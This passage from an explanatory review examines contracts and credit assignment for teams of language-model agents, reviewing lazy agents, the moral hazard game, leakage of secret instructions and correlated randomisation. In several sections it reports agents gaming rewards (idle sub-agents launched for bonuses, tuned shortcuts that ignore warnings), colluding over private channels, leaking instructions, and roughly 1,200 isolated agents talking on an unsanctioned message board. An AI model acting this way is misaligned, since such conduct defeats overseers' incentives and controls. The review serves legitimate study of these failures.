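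Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a pair of small language models, one of which plans a solution to a maths problem while the other writes it out. C3's ranking of alternative messages, based on four continuations of each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs, and only 0.73 between two rankings that were both based on 16 continuations. They then trained the pair with each kind of credit, using eight runs' worth of samples per problem and five random seeds. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 82.8 per cent with C3, 74.5 per cent with one shared score per run and 69.3 per cent with a critic.

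The measurements get worse in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations at the opening step in half and compared the message rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mostly because the first agent's message matters less in longer chains. The variance of the messages' true values fell from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten, while the noise only doubled. On those figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 continuations per message, instead of four, to match the two-agent chain's reliability. Small contributions make a fixed contract expensive, and they are also the hardest to measure.

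### Lazy agents

Some language-model teams develop something like free riding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, in which one agent plans, another carries out the reasoning, and both train on a single reward for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, they hid its message from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, and it often left its turn blank or copied the planner. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent afterwards. A prompt that discouraged trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent.

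The shared reward was only part of the cause. The training formula divided each run's update by its number of turns, so when two runs earned the same reward, the shorter one usually had more effect on training. Runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, added a reward for influence, and taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. The table gives results for a model with seven billion parameters.

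| Training | Average over seven maths tests | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 55.1 | 48.6 |
| Two agents, shared reward (ReMA) | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 52.3 |
| Full method without the influence reward | – | 45.3 |
| Full method with the division kept | – | 47.9 |
| Full method without restarts | – | 50.6 |

Measuring influence clearly helped, but influence differs from contribution, because a misleading message can strongly influence the next agent. The lazy agent also wasn't avoiding effort that it disliked, so an overseer who finds a lazy subsystem should check the training formula for faults before redesigning the contract.

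Li and colleagues trained a team in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. They rewarded the Thinker for its contribution, measured as the joint result minus the result when the Solver works alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models in their main comparison. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a set of competition problems, one model rose from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent and another fell from 57.5 to 45.0. These were single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The method also can't measure the Solver's contribution in the same way, because a team without a Solver gives no answer.

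*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the same idea to a planner that delegates searches and calculations to workers. Each worker's credit is the change in the final result when the training program masks that worker's contribution, and the planner receives a share of the workers' positive credits. On 200 multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 47.0 per cent with a shared reward to 50.8 per cent when both roles received credit. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6 per cent, and crediting only the workers gave 48.0 per cent. The gain from crediting both exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but it amounts to only seven or eight questions.

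The credits also showed that, even after training, only 13 per cent of the calls to workers improved the result and 4 per cent harmed it. Removing any one of the other calls changed nothing. Computing all the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 per cent fewer tokens per question. The designers could also compute credit for only a random fraction of workers, which is close to a random audit. An audit contract would divide the credit by that fraction to keep the average incentive the same.

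A measured contribution is only as accurate as the grading of the final answer. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. Without the worker, the planner guessed "Democratic–Republican", which evidently matched the answer key, so the worker received negative credit.

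### When a replay differs from the original run

For a replay to be fair, Chen and colleagues require that the record contain everything that affects what happens next, or that the system draw any missing random part afresh from the right distribution. The record has to include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If something relevant is missing, such as the state of a website that has since changed, the measured credit is not guaranteed to be correct.

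Even a complete record may not reproduce a run exactly. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, cut solutions to school maths problems at points where the model had nearly chosen a different word, and compared continuations from each option to estimate the credit for that choice. Excluding cases where the credit was consistently zero, two identical replays differed on whether it was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23 per cent of cases. Rebuilding the model's state from the text, as most methods do, added 14 to 28 percentage points to that rate. The cause was rounding, which varies with how the server groups its calculations. When Matteson switched to software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, the differences disappeared.

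Most of these changes were between zero and a small credit, and they roughly averaged out. Training can tolerate them because it averages over many runs, but a principal who checks rarely and pays a large bonus based on one replay is much more exposed to them.

Longer tasks leave more room for reruns to diverge. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt the working environment of coding agents partway through their tasks and let the same model continue. Despite settings meant to remove randomness, one model took a different path in about half of the cases and another in more than 90 per cent. None of the 359 reruns changed the outcome, but the models solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks, so few reruns could have turned a success into a failure. Gonuguntla also used old logs to try to predict the outcome if a different model took over midway. In all five cases where either the predicted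 or the real outcome was a success, the prediction was wrong.

Counting effort directly avoids replays but can reward unproductive work. In one of Gonuguntla's comparisons, the larger model used up its 50 steps without submitting anything in 24 of 30 tasks, and the smaller model did so in 17. An audit that counted steps would have recorded high effort in all of those runs. If pay depends on tokens or steps, agents have a reason to produce more of them, so the check has to establish that the work was useful. That often means judging the output, which depends partly on luck. In the OR project, a principal who sees whether each subtask succeeded still has to pay each agent 1.11 on average, although this is far below 13.44.

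### When the team problem returns

Auditing is worthwhile only if checks cost less than the surplus they save. Compared with a fixed contract that has both agents work, a perfect check saves 12.4 per agent in the OR project but only 0.11 in the AND project, if the principal can rely on the good equilibrium. With a check on one run in ten, the AND principal should pay no more than about 1.1 per check. The principal could check less often only by offering larger bonuses, so if no payment may exceed B, the checking probability q cannot fall below c/B.

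Measuring each contribution tends to take more computation as the team grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that replaying messages takes more computation as their number and the length of the run increase. There is also little experience with larger teams. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), found only four core methods of assigning credit among several agents, compared with 52 for reasoning models and other agents.

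The principal may be unable to inspect some agents, for instance because a vendor will not share its logs or allow reruns. Suppose the principal in the OR project can check agent A perfectly but sees only the joint result for agent B. Under public payments, A costs 1 plus the checks and B still costs 13.44, so profit is at most 330.7. That is halfway between the profit under the best fixed contract and the first-best profit, and the remaining loss comes entirely from B.

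## Do AI agents respond to their private share of the reward?

Fixed contracts, secret assignments and audit bonuses all rely on an agent comparing what it expects to earn by working with the effort the work takes. People usually do this, because they want money and have other uses for their time. A language model doesn't need money, and its designer can simply tell it to work. Whether it responds to a reward depends on what counts as the reward and on what else it was trained to pursue.

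### What payment can mean

In the simplest form of payment, the designer tells the model in the prompt how many points it earns for a success and loses for its effort, and hopes that it acts accordingly. This might work because language models learn from text by people who respond to money, which is why *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests verbal offers of money on them.

There is only weak evidence that stated payoffs matter in general. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how closely models' choices fitted those of someone maximising a consistent set of preferences, where 1 is a perfect fit. Deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score for choices about risk by only 0.004. Raising the stakes up to a thousandfold made Qwen's choices less consistent.

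*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between what language models prefer and how they behave. In one experiment, every prompt offered the same good outcome, funding for a healthcare programme at a children's hospital, and some prompts also urged the model to perform well. The urging improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and output produced with it won 77 per cent of paired comparisons. The models could evidently make more effort than they did without urging, and an overseer does not need a contract to get that effort if asking is enough.

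A reward in training works differently, because it makes the rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the model knows about the reward. Agents can respond strongly but too literally. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes coordinating agents that collect a bonus for parallel work by launching sub-agents that do nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct their lazy agents by having another model score every turn, but the laziness persisted, which they attributed to agents exploiting the scores.

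The agents may also belong to a vendor that earns a fee for each answer and pays for its own computation. Such a vendor has a commercial reason to save tokens and can build or train its agents to do so. The theory applies most directly here, because a firm is weighing payment against cost.

### A game with a hidden hazard

The most detailed test of payoffs stated in a prompt is Dane Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each have a case with several options and can see how much each option is worth. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

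1. Each agent either answers an easy question, which earns 0.35, or pays a query cost k to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case. It cannot do both.
2. An agent that made the query can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. The right choice is the most valuable safe option, and it earns the agent 0.15. If both agents choose correctly, the team succeeds and each receives another 0.50.

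The query is the costly effort. An agent that makes it gives up k plus the 0.35 it could have earned, and the warning directly helps only the other agent. The table shows an agent's payoff when k is 0.10, assuming that agents pass on and follow every warning and choose wrongly without one.

| | The other agent queries | The other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
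| Answer own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to query, but also for neither to query, because an agent that pays for a query earns nothing from it if the other doesn't query. The agents' efforts are complements, and a pair can get stuck with neither querying, as in the AND project.

The game also reproduces Holmström's obstacle. The pair gains from two queries as long as k is below 0.30. But an agent that stops querying saves 0.35 + k and gives up only its team reward, so with equal rewards of 0.50 both will query only if k is at most 0.15. Unequal rewards do not help, because raising one agent's reward lowers the other's by the same amount. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, no division of the team reward makes both agents willing to query, even though both would benefit if they did.

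### Five models at the boundary

To test the response to pay alone, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script. A query now always led to team success, and a local answer always led to failure. The two team rewards together come to 1, so an agent with a share α of them receives α if the team succeeds. Its gain from querying is

α − 0.35 − k,

and an agent that maximises its own payoff should query when α is above 0.35 + k. At a query cost of 0.10, for example, it should query for any share above 0.45.

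Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of share and cost. Each model made 45 decisions per combination, or 3,015 in total. Malenfant also asked each model 1,005 questions to check whether it could identify which action had the higher payoff. The table shows how often each model queried.

| Model | Share 0.05 too low | Share exactly at the boundary | Share 0.05 above | All decisions where querying was a loss | Mean error of the estimated boundary |
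|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% | – |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved like the agents in the theory. In 1,395 decisions where querying would have cost them more than it earned, neither queried once. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every share and cost, so there is no boundary between querying and not querying to estimate for them.

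The errors in the last column make the first two models look less exact than they were. Malenfant estimated each boundary by drawing a straight line between the query rates at neighbouring shares, which were 0.05 apart, and finding where it crossed 50 per cent. A model that never queried at the boundary and always queried at the next share up would have an error of 0.025 without making a mistake. Nemotron's error was almost the same, at 0.024. Sol's was smaller because it queried about two thirds of the time at ties.

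A payment of c / Δᵢ leaves the agent exactly indifferent, so whether it works depends on how the agent breaks ties. Dütting and colleagues describe the standard assumption in contract theory that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Opus and Fable always did so at the boundary, but Nemotron almost never did. A principal with agents like Nemotron has to pay a little extra. A share 0.05 above the boundary was enough, and smaller margins may be too. At a query cost of 0.10, the 0.05 margin raises the payment by a ninth.

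Mixed equilibria are more vulnerable to this habit because they leave agents indifferent by design. If two agents in the OR project each expected the other to mix as intended but broke ties as Nemotron did, both would nearly always rest, and the principal would earn about 70 instead of 324.3.

### Querying at a loss

Fable queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3 per cent. Both understood the payoffs, since they answered every comprehension question correctly. Malenfant asked for a one-line reason with each decision, and the reasons often included an accurate comparison of the two payoffs, which the model then disregarded. In one typical reply, Fable noted that its payoff was 0.50 for the local answer and 0.45 for the query, and said it would not "trade safety of the linked case" for so small a gain. When Opus queried despite the lower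 payoff, it usually gave a similar reason. Muse followed the private payoff in some replies and cited a duty to warn in others.

Malenfant acknowledges that these reasons may not have caused the choices. The set-up also encouraged such reasons. The script guaranteed that a local answer would lead the other agent into an unsafe choice, and the instructions asked for a check on "safety or format" alongside the payoff check. A subsystem deciding whether to spend another thousand tokens on a routine calculation would have less reason to consider safety.

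Still, the pattern fits earlier work. Malenfant cites a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, who gave language models an online shopping task with conflicting principals. They found that a model's alignment training could override what its immediate user wanted. A contract for such an agent adds an incentive to those it already has from training.

For a principal who has calculated the smallest sufficient payment, the departures have different consequences:

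- Fable would have done most of the work for nothing. With a share of zero it still queried about 95 per cent of the time, so a payment at the boundary would have bought very little extra effort.
- Muse also queried often at low shares, but a higher share made it more reliable. Its rate rose by 23 points between a share of zero and a share of one.
- Opus is the awkward case. Averaged over the nine query costs, it queried about 67 per cent of the time with a share of zero, 15 per cent with a share just below the boundary, and always at the boundary or above.

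A principal who pays an agent like Opus slightly too little could therefore get much less effort than one who pays it nothing, whereas in the standard model a payment below c / Δᵢ is merely wasted. A principal unsure of the agent's costs would then have to choose between a generous payment and none.

### When the other agent is also free to choose

The scripted partner removes the team problem, because the model knows its query will succeed. In the full game, where both agents are copies of the same model and make their own choices, all five models again queried less as the cost rose. The table shows the percentage of agents that queried, from 45 games at each cost.

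| Query cost | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 70 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 87 | 53 | 46 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 77 | 59 | 48 | 52 | 53 | 8 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 49 | 42 | 39 | 36 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| Fable 5 | 56 | 28 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 70 | 80 | 90 | – | – | – | – |

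Fable did almost the opposite of what it had done with the scripted partner. At a cost of 0.15, it queried in only 6 per cent of cases, possibly because its query no longer guaranteed the other agent's safety. A principal could not have predicted Fable's effort in the full game from its generosity in the simpler test.

Sol changed in the other direction. It kept querying most of the time at costs between 0.15 and 0.30, where an agent maximising only its own payoff would have stopped. It queried less than half the time only when queries no longer benefited the pair. The scripted test had told the models to maximise their private payoff, whereas the full game scores the pair's average payoff. Sol may have pursued whichever objective it was given. If so, an overseer who writes the prompt could remove much of the free-riding by stating the team's objective instead of a private one.

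Some of the fall in queries came from invalid responses rather than incentives. The scoring treats a missing action as a decision not to query, so an agent that fails to answer in the right format looks like one that shirks. As the cost rose, the share of Muse agents that gave a valid response at every stage fell from 72 to 3 per cent, and Muse never earned the local reward in this test. Sol and Opus gave valid responses throughout, and when they stopped querying they answered the local question instead.

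Effort also did not guarantee success. At the standard cost of 0.10, the team success rate in the main comparison was 100 per cent for Sol, 78 for Opus, 22 for Muse, 20 for Nemotron and zero for Fable. Among the smaller models, Gemma-2-2B queried 78 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of its agents received a correct warning and then chose the right option, so a contract that raised its query rate further would have achieved little.

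### The mixed equilibrium that nobody tested

The last row of the table comes from Malenfant's analysis of the game's equilibria. If the other agent queries with probability p, a query is worth 0.50p to an agent with an equal share of the team reward, and costs it 0.35 + k. The two are equal when

p = (0.35 + k) / 0.50,

which is 0.90 at the standard cost. If both agents query with that probability, each expects a payoff of 0.485, compared with 0.55 if both always query. This agrees with the theorem that mixing gains nothing when efforts are complements.

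Neither experiment tests whether models play this equilibrium. The scripted partner queries every time, so models never face a partner who randomises, and the full game measures how often models query but does not require them to randomise. The full game does offer indirect evidence. In the mixed equilibrium, agents query more as the cost rises, because each needs more assurance that the other will query too. All five models queried less as the cost rose. Opus's rate of 90 per cent at a cost of 0.10 matches the equilibrium exactly, but its rates at the neighbouring costs show that this is a coincidence. Foster's models also had difficulty adjusting to another player's incentives instead of their own.

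In larger groups, an agent needs to be even more confident that each of the others will query, because the team succeeds only if every agent does. With equal shares, the threshold for each of the others is 0.90 raised to the power 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. In a group of ten, an agent should query only if it thinks each of the others is at least 98.8 per cent likely to. The pay for being part of a successful team does not change with group size.

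Opus's query rate fell from 90 per cent in pairs to 74 per cent in groups of three and 15 per cent in groups of ten, while it answered the local question increasingly often. This pattern is consistent with doubt about the others, although the experiment did not measure what the models expected. Sol still queried 96 per cent of the time in groups of ten, but its teams succeeded only 69 per cent of the time. That is close to the 66 per cent expected if ten agents each had an independent 96 per cent chance of choosing correctly. A principal who needs every member to succeed would therefore see many failures even if hardly anyone shirked.

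### Success without the effort

Malenfant next tested models that learned from the reward instead of reading about it. In a method called GEPA, a model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then proposes better instructions for itself. The scores came from the game's overall payoff, in which team success carries the most weight.

The tuned instructions raised Muse's team success from 22 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. Muse had found that it could ignore the warnings and choose the second most valuable option, because the most valuable one is always unsafe in the standard version of the game. Three separate tuning runs all produced this shortcut.

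The shortcut is the right response given the payoffs. Two agents that query and warn each other earn 0.55 each, while two that use the shortcut also keep the reward for the local question and earn 1.00 each. Contracts that pay for success also stop working once the agents know the rule. A query then adds nothing to the probability of success, so Δᵢ is zero and no payment for success can make the query worthwhile.

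The tuned instructions would satisfy a principal who wanted only successful results, as long as the rule for which options were unsafe stayed the same. Malenfant kept the instructions fixed and changed that rule. Muse's team success fell to 12.5 per cent when safety was unrelated to value, and to zero when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. Without tuning, Muse succeeded 89 and 100 per cent of the time in these versions, respectively. For Opus, two of three tuning runs produced the same shortcut and failed in the same way. The third produced instructions to query every time and succeeded in every version.

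Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), rewards queries for the difference they make:

- For each visible case, it creates several versions that look identical but have different unsafe options. No rule based only on what the agent can see gives the right answer in all of them.
- It replays each version with and without the query, and follows the consequences through to the other agent's final choice.
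- It tunes the query, the warning and the use of the warning in separate stages, and then all three together. In the last stage, a query earns credit only if it raises the score in every version after its costs.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every test game, whichever options were unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99 per cent of the time, but its teams succeeded in only 42 to 54 per cent of games, because the agents often failed to use the warnings they received.

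The strict credit in the last stage contributed little to the two perfect records. For Opus it was zero in all 32 cases used to choose the final instructions, because an agent without a warning sometimes guesses correctly, which makes the query a waste. CREDIT accepted changes to either model's instructions only in the first stage. That stage compares the worst outcome with a query to the worst outcome without one, assuming that the other agent receives and follows a correct warning.

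CREDIT also restored more effort than the work required. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, agents could safely choose the most valuable option without a warning. Opus still queried every time, although none of its queries improved the score. It earned 0.55 per agent, but would have earned 1.00 by answering the local question and choosing the obvious option. Agents trained this way are a safeguard against a change in the environment, but they lose reward by making unnecessary queries. Whether the safeguard is worth that loss depends on how much harm a missed hazard would do.

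### When effort costs tokens

In the hazard game, the cost of a query is only a number in the prompt, since querying takes the model no more computation than answering. Sreenivas and Larson tie the cost to the tokens that an agent actually spends. A model that spends x tokens reaches an accuracy of

M · (1 − e^(−rx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and r measures how quickly it gets there. Setting the gain from one more token equal to its price c gives the agent's best budget, (1/r) · ln(α/τ), where α is its share of the output's value and τ = c / (M · r) is the threshold below which it spends nothing. (Tokens that a model must spend before it produces any correct answers come on top of this.)

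When an agent can choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, its response to its share of the reward jumps at the point where it switches models. One example uses two Llama models, with one billion and three billion parameters, on maths problems. The larger model costs four times as much per token, and the agent should switch to it at a share of 0.367. On the fitted curves, accuracy then rises from about 47 to 70 per cent, and the principal's profit rises from 30 to 45. If the principal wanted the agent to use the smaller model, the best share to offer would be 0.14, which would give a profit of 37.

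Sreenivas and Larson then let a simple learning algorithm choose the model and the token budget by trial and error. It switched to the larger model at a share of 0.409 instead of the predicted 0.367, and in most other pairings it also came within 10 to 15 per cent of the theoretical threshold. But a principal who offered this agent 0.367 would get the smaller model and earn 30, while an offer of 0.41 would earn about 42. As at Malenfant's boundary, slightly overpaying costs the principal far less than slightly underpaying.

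Language models made the same choice less accurately. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B each received the profit formula, the token prices and a log of the last 20 rounds. All three picked the larger Llama model more often as the share rose, but Qwen and DeepSeek picked it too often at low shares, and all three set token budgets that were too small. They had to estimate how accuracy depended on tokens, whereas Malenfant's models chose between two payoffs that were already calculated. An agent can respond to its share in the right direction and still be too imprecise for a contract that relies on an exact threshold.

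In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), language models play both principal and agent in a repeated game. The principal chooses between an enforceable incentive contract, a contract based on trust and one with a bonus, and the agent decides how much costly effort to make. According to Malenfant's summary, the principals preferred enforceable incentives to trust, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium. This suggests that stronger reasoning will make agents fit the theory better, but that is not certain, because Fable and Opus both understood their payoffs perfectly and often did not maximise them.

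Since models differ this much, an overseer may have to test the agents it plans to use before it sets their pay. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) supports the idea that behaviour in small games carries over to real tasks. In one of its games, the lowest effort in the group matters most, and human players usually slide to low effort within five to ten rounds. Another, a team production game inspired partly by Holmström, multiplies the members' contributions and requires every group to reach a threshold before anyone is paid. But Fable's behaviour reversed between Malenfant's two tests, which suggests that the overseer would need to test each agent with the same partners, payoffs and instructions it will have on the job.

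## Can secret assignments survive among AI agents?

Any contract works only if the agents respond to pay. A randomised contract also requires that they not know each other's instructions and that they trust the principal's account of the draw. If they learn by trial and error, they must be able to learn from rare bonuses. A mixed equilibrium under fixed payments requires the agents to randomise independently.

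### If the agents compare instructions

In the two-agent project that no fixed contract could make profitable, the plans "both work", "only A works" and "only B works" are equally likely. An agent that works alone and succeeds receives a bonus of 2.

Suppose the agents compare instructions and learn that both are to work. Neither can earn a bonus, so both rest and the project fails. If they learn instead that only one of them is to work, that agent expects pay of 0.8 for effort that costs 0.4, so it works. The two plans that lose money therefore still go ahead, but the principal no longer profits from the third, and its average result falls from a gain of 0.067 to a loss of 0.267.

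The exchange raises each agent's average payoff after effort from zero to 0.133. The agents also have no reason to lie, because A's bonus depends on whether the principal told B to rest, and A cannot change that by lying.

The scheme can survive a few leaks. If the agents compare instructions in a fraction λ of projects, and each lone assignment has probability e, the principal's profit is

(1 − 2e) · (0.2 − λ).

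Once λ passes 0.2, the scheme loses money whatever bonus and odds the principal sets. In the OR project with v = 348, the competing fixed contract earns 318.3 and needs no secrecy. The table shows how often the agents can compare instructions before the fixed contract earns as much as the scheme.

| Scheme | Profit if instructions stay secret | What happens when both learn that both are to work | Leak rate at which the fixed contract catches up |
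|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for lone workers, each alone 1% of the time | 342.2 | Both rest | 8.5% |
| Bonus for lone workers, each alone 10% of the time | 337.8 | Both rest | 8.5% |
| Secret assignments, fixed payments of 5.20 | 327.4 | One rests | 52% |

These figures assume that both agents learn the plan. In the OR project, if only B learns it, B rests, but A keeps working because it still does not know whether it is alone. This one-way leak lowers the project's expected value by 25.7 instead of 285. A pipeline in which B reads A's output before starting has a one-way leak in every run. With 1 per cent lone assignments, the principal would still earn 317 from such a pipeline, about the same as under the fixed contract. In the project with complements, where a lone worker succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, the scheme breaks even when a third of projects have a one-way leak.

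### Do language models keep secrets from each other?

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) put three to seven agents into each of 200 simulated negotiations where private information mattered to the deal. Even when told explicitly what to keep private, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5.0 per cent of the private items and hinted at another 20.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully disclosed 10.2 per cent and hinted at another 40.5 per cent.

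If two agents disclosed their instructions independently at these rates, both would learn the plan in about 1 per cent of projects or fewer, counting only full disclosures. Including hints, the figure would be 6 per cent for GPT-5, below the 8.5 per cent that the OR scheme can tolerate, and 26 per cent for Gemini, above it. Assuming independence is optimistic, because one agent's disclosure can prompt the other's. On the other hand, these rates may overstate leakage in other settings, because the models date from 2025 and the negotiations gave them a reason to discuss their private information. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports much lower leakage, roughly 1 to 5 per cent, in conversations between small open models.

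Models may also leak more when told that the recipient is an AI agent. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, asked four older models for sensitive records and varied only the description of the recipient. In plain text, 83 per cent of replies leaked something when the recipient was described as human, and 95 per cent did when it was described as an AI agent. The difference almost vanished when replies had to follow a fixed data format. The evidence is weak, because the requests were designed to extract data and a controlled follow-up did not confirm the effect on one of the models. Still, a principal that must let its agents talk could restrict them to a fixed format with no field for instructions.

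Agents that have already agreed to work together against others share far more. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of models used a secret channel during a card game, and 79.6 per cent of their 1,869 messages revealed private cards.

Secret assignments can also break down without ill intent. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents in cooperative teams a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude. One example message in the paper is friendly, though. In it, an agent says which task it is taking, suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, and asks what the other will pick. This exchange is good practice in an ordinary team, but under secret assignments it removes the reason to work.

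Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents often planned in their messages to collude but then did not. If agents with secret assignments behaved like this, they would compare instructions and work anyway. A model like Fable 5, which paid for queries at a loss in the hazard game, might do the same.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion between pricing agents is harder to sustain when they differ in patience or in access to market data. This gives only limited reassurance that secret assignments will survive. Price-fixing is fragile because each firm gains by undercutting the other, so the agreement needs a threat of punishment. Agents that have compared instructions need no threat, because resting is already each one's best choice.

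The principal can try to prevent all communication between the agents, but that may be difficult. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

### A principal that denies the bonus

Cacciamani and colleagues assume that the principal commits to the odds and the payments before it sends any instructions. Without that commitment, when A works alone and succeeds, the principal can easily avoid paying the bonus by claiming that B was also instructed to work. In the OR project with 1 per cent lone assignments, each such lie saves the principal 132.7.

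An agent told to work would take a long time to notice that the principal was withholding its bonuses, because it earns one only 0.93 per cent of the time even if the principal is honest. It would have to go unpaid about 320 times in a row before the chance of such a run under an honest principal fell below 5 per cent. With 10 per cent lone assignments, 28 times would be enough. Under a fixed contract, an agent that sees a success knows at once that it should have been paid.

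The agents could catch the lie by comparing instructions after the project, when it no longer affects their effort. But B's word proves little unless the principal signed the instruction, and a channel that opens afterwards may be hard to keep closed beforehand. A record sealed in advance avoids both problems:

1. The principal draws the plan and attaches a long random string to it.
2. It runs the two through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint.
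3. It sends each agent a signed copy of that agent's own instruction.
4. After the result, it publishes the plan and the string. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

The principal cannot switch plans afterwards, because finding another plan and string with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The random string stops the agents from reading the plan early. Without it, they could compute the fingerprint of each of the three possible plans and see which one matched. The contract must also cover the case where the principal refuses to open the record. The simplest rule is that, after a success, the principal owes the bonus to every agent with an instruction to work.

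The seal does not stop the principal from cheating at the draw. A principal that announced 1 per cent lone assignments but never made any would earn about 3 more per project for as long as the agents believed it, and its sealed records would all be genuine. The agents could count the opened records and become suspicious after about 150 without a lone assignment. A better remedy is for the principal and the agents to share the draw. The principal seals a long random number, the agents then publish their own, and a published rule turns the sum into a plan. The principal cannot steer the draw because it seals its number before seeing the agents' number, and the agents cannot work out the plan because the principal's number is still hidden. The blockchain protocols for drawing secret instructions, mentioned earlier, would run the draw without the principal.

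How much this matters depends on the kind of agent. A vendor needs a promise it can enforce. A model that reads about its reward in a prompt has to take the description on trust, although it could check a fingerprint if it had a code tool. An agent in training needs no promise, because it learns from the scores it receives.

### Independent choices

The mix in the OR project, where each agent works with probability 0.92 for a payment of 7.84, earns the principal 324.3 only if the agents' choices are independent. If both agents instead base their choice on the same random event, each still works 92 per cent of the time, but they always work or rest together. The project then succeeds with probability 0.926 instead of 0.976, and profit falls to 307.8, about 10 below the best pure contract. The mix loses its advantage over that contract if the agents use the same random event more than about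 36 per cent of the time. An agent that understood that their choices always matched would not work for 7.84, because whenever it worked, the other would be working too.

Language models are poor at randomising on their own, as Foster found. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time and "0" otherwise, and the models almost always answered "0". Raising one model's temperature, the setting that makes its output more varied, had almost no effect.

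Agents that can see their past choices get closer to the requested average, but their choices become more predictable. When Foster showed the models their earlier answers and asked for an even split, five of the six came close to one half, mostly by alternating. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent draws would have produced about 12 such sequences. A partner that had watched one of these agents could often tell when it was about to rest.

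Two agents' random choices may also be correlated. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied groups of four copies of the same model. The copies could not communicate, and each group did best if a third of them took part in an activity. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often used an irrelevant identifier in the prompt as a source of randomness, taking part if its numerical value was low. This worked well when each agent had a different random identifier. When the agents shared one identifier, 91 per cent of Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 per cent expected from independent choices. The average participation rate hardly changed, so a principal that checked only the average would have missed the correlation.

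Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity to 61 and 69 per cent. Distinct identifiers did not solve the problem if they began with the same timestamp, because they all had low values and more than 90 per cent of the agents took part instead of a third. AI subsystems that work on one task will often share a task number or a creation time, so they are exposed to both problems.

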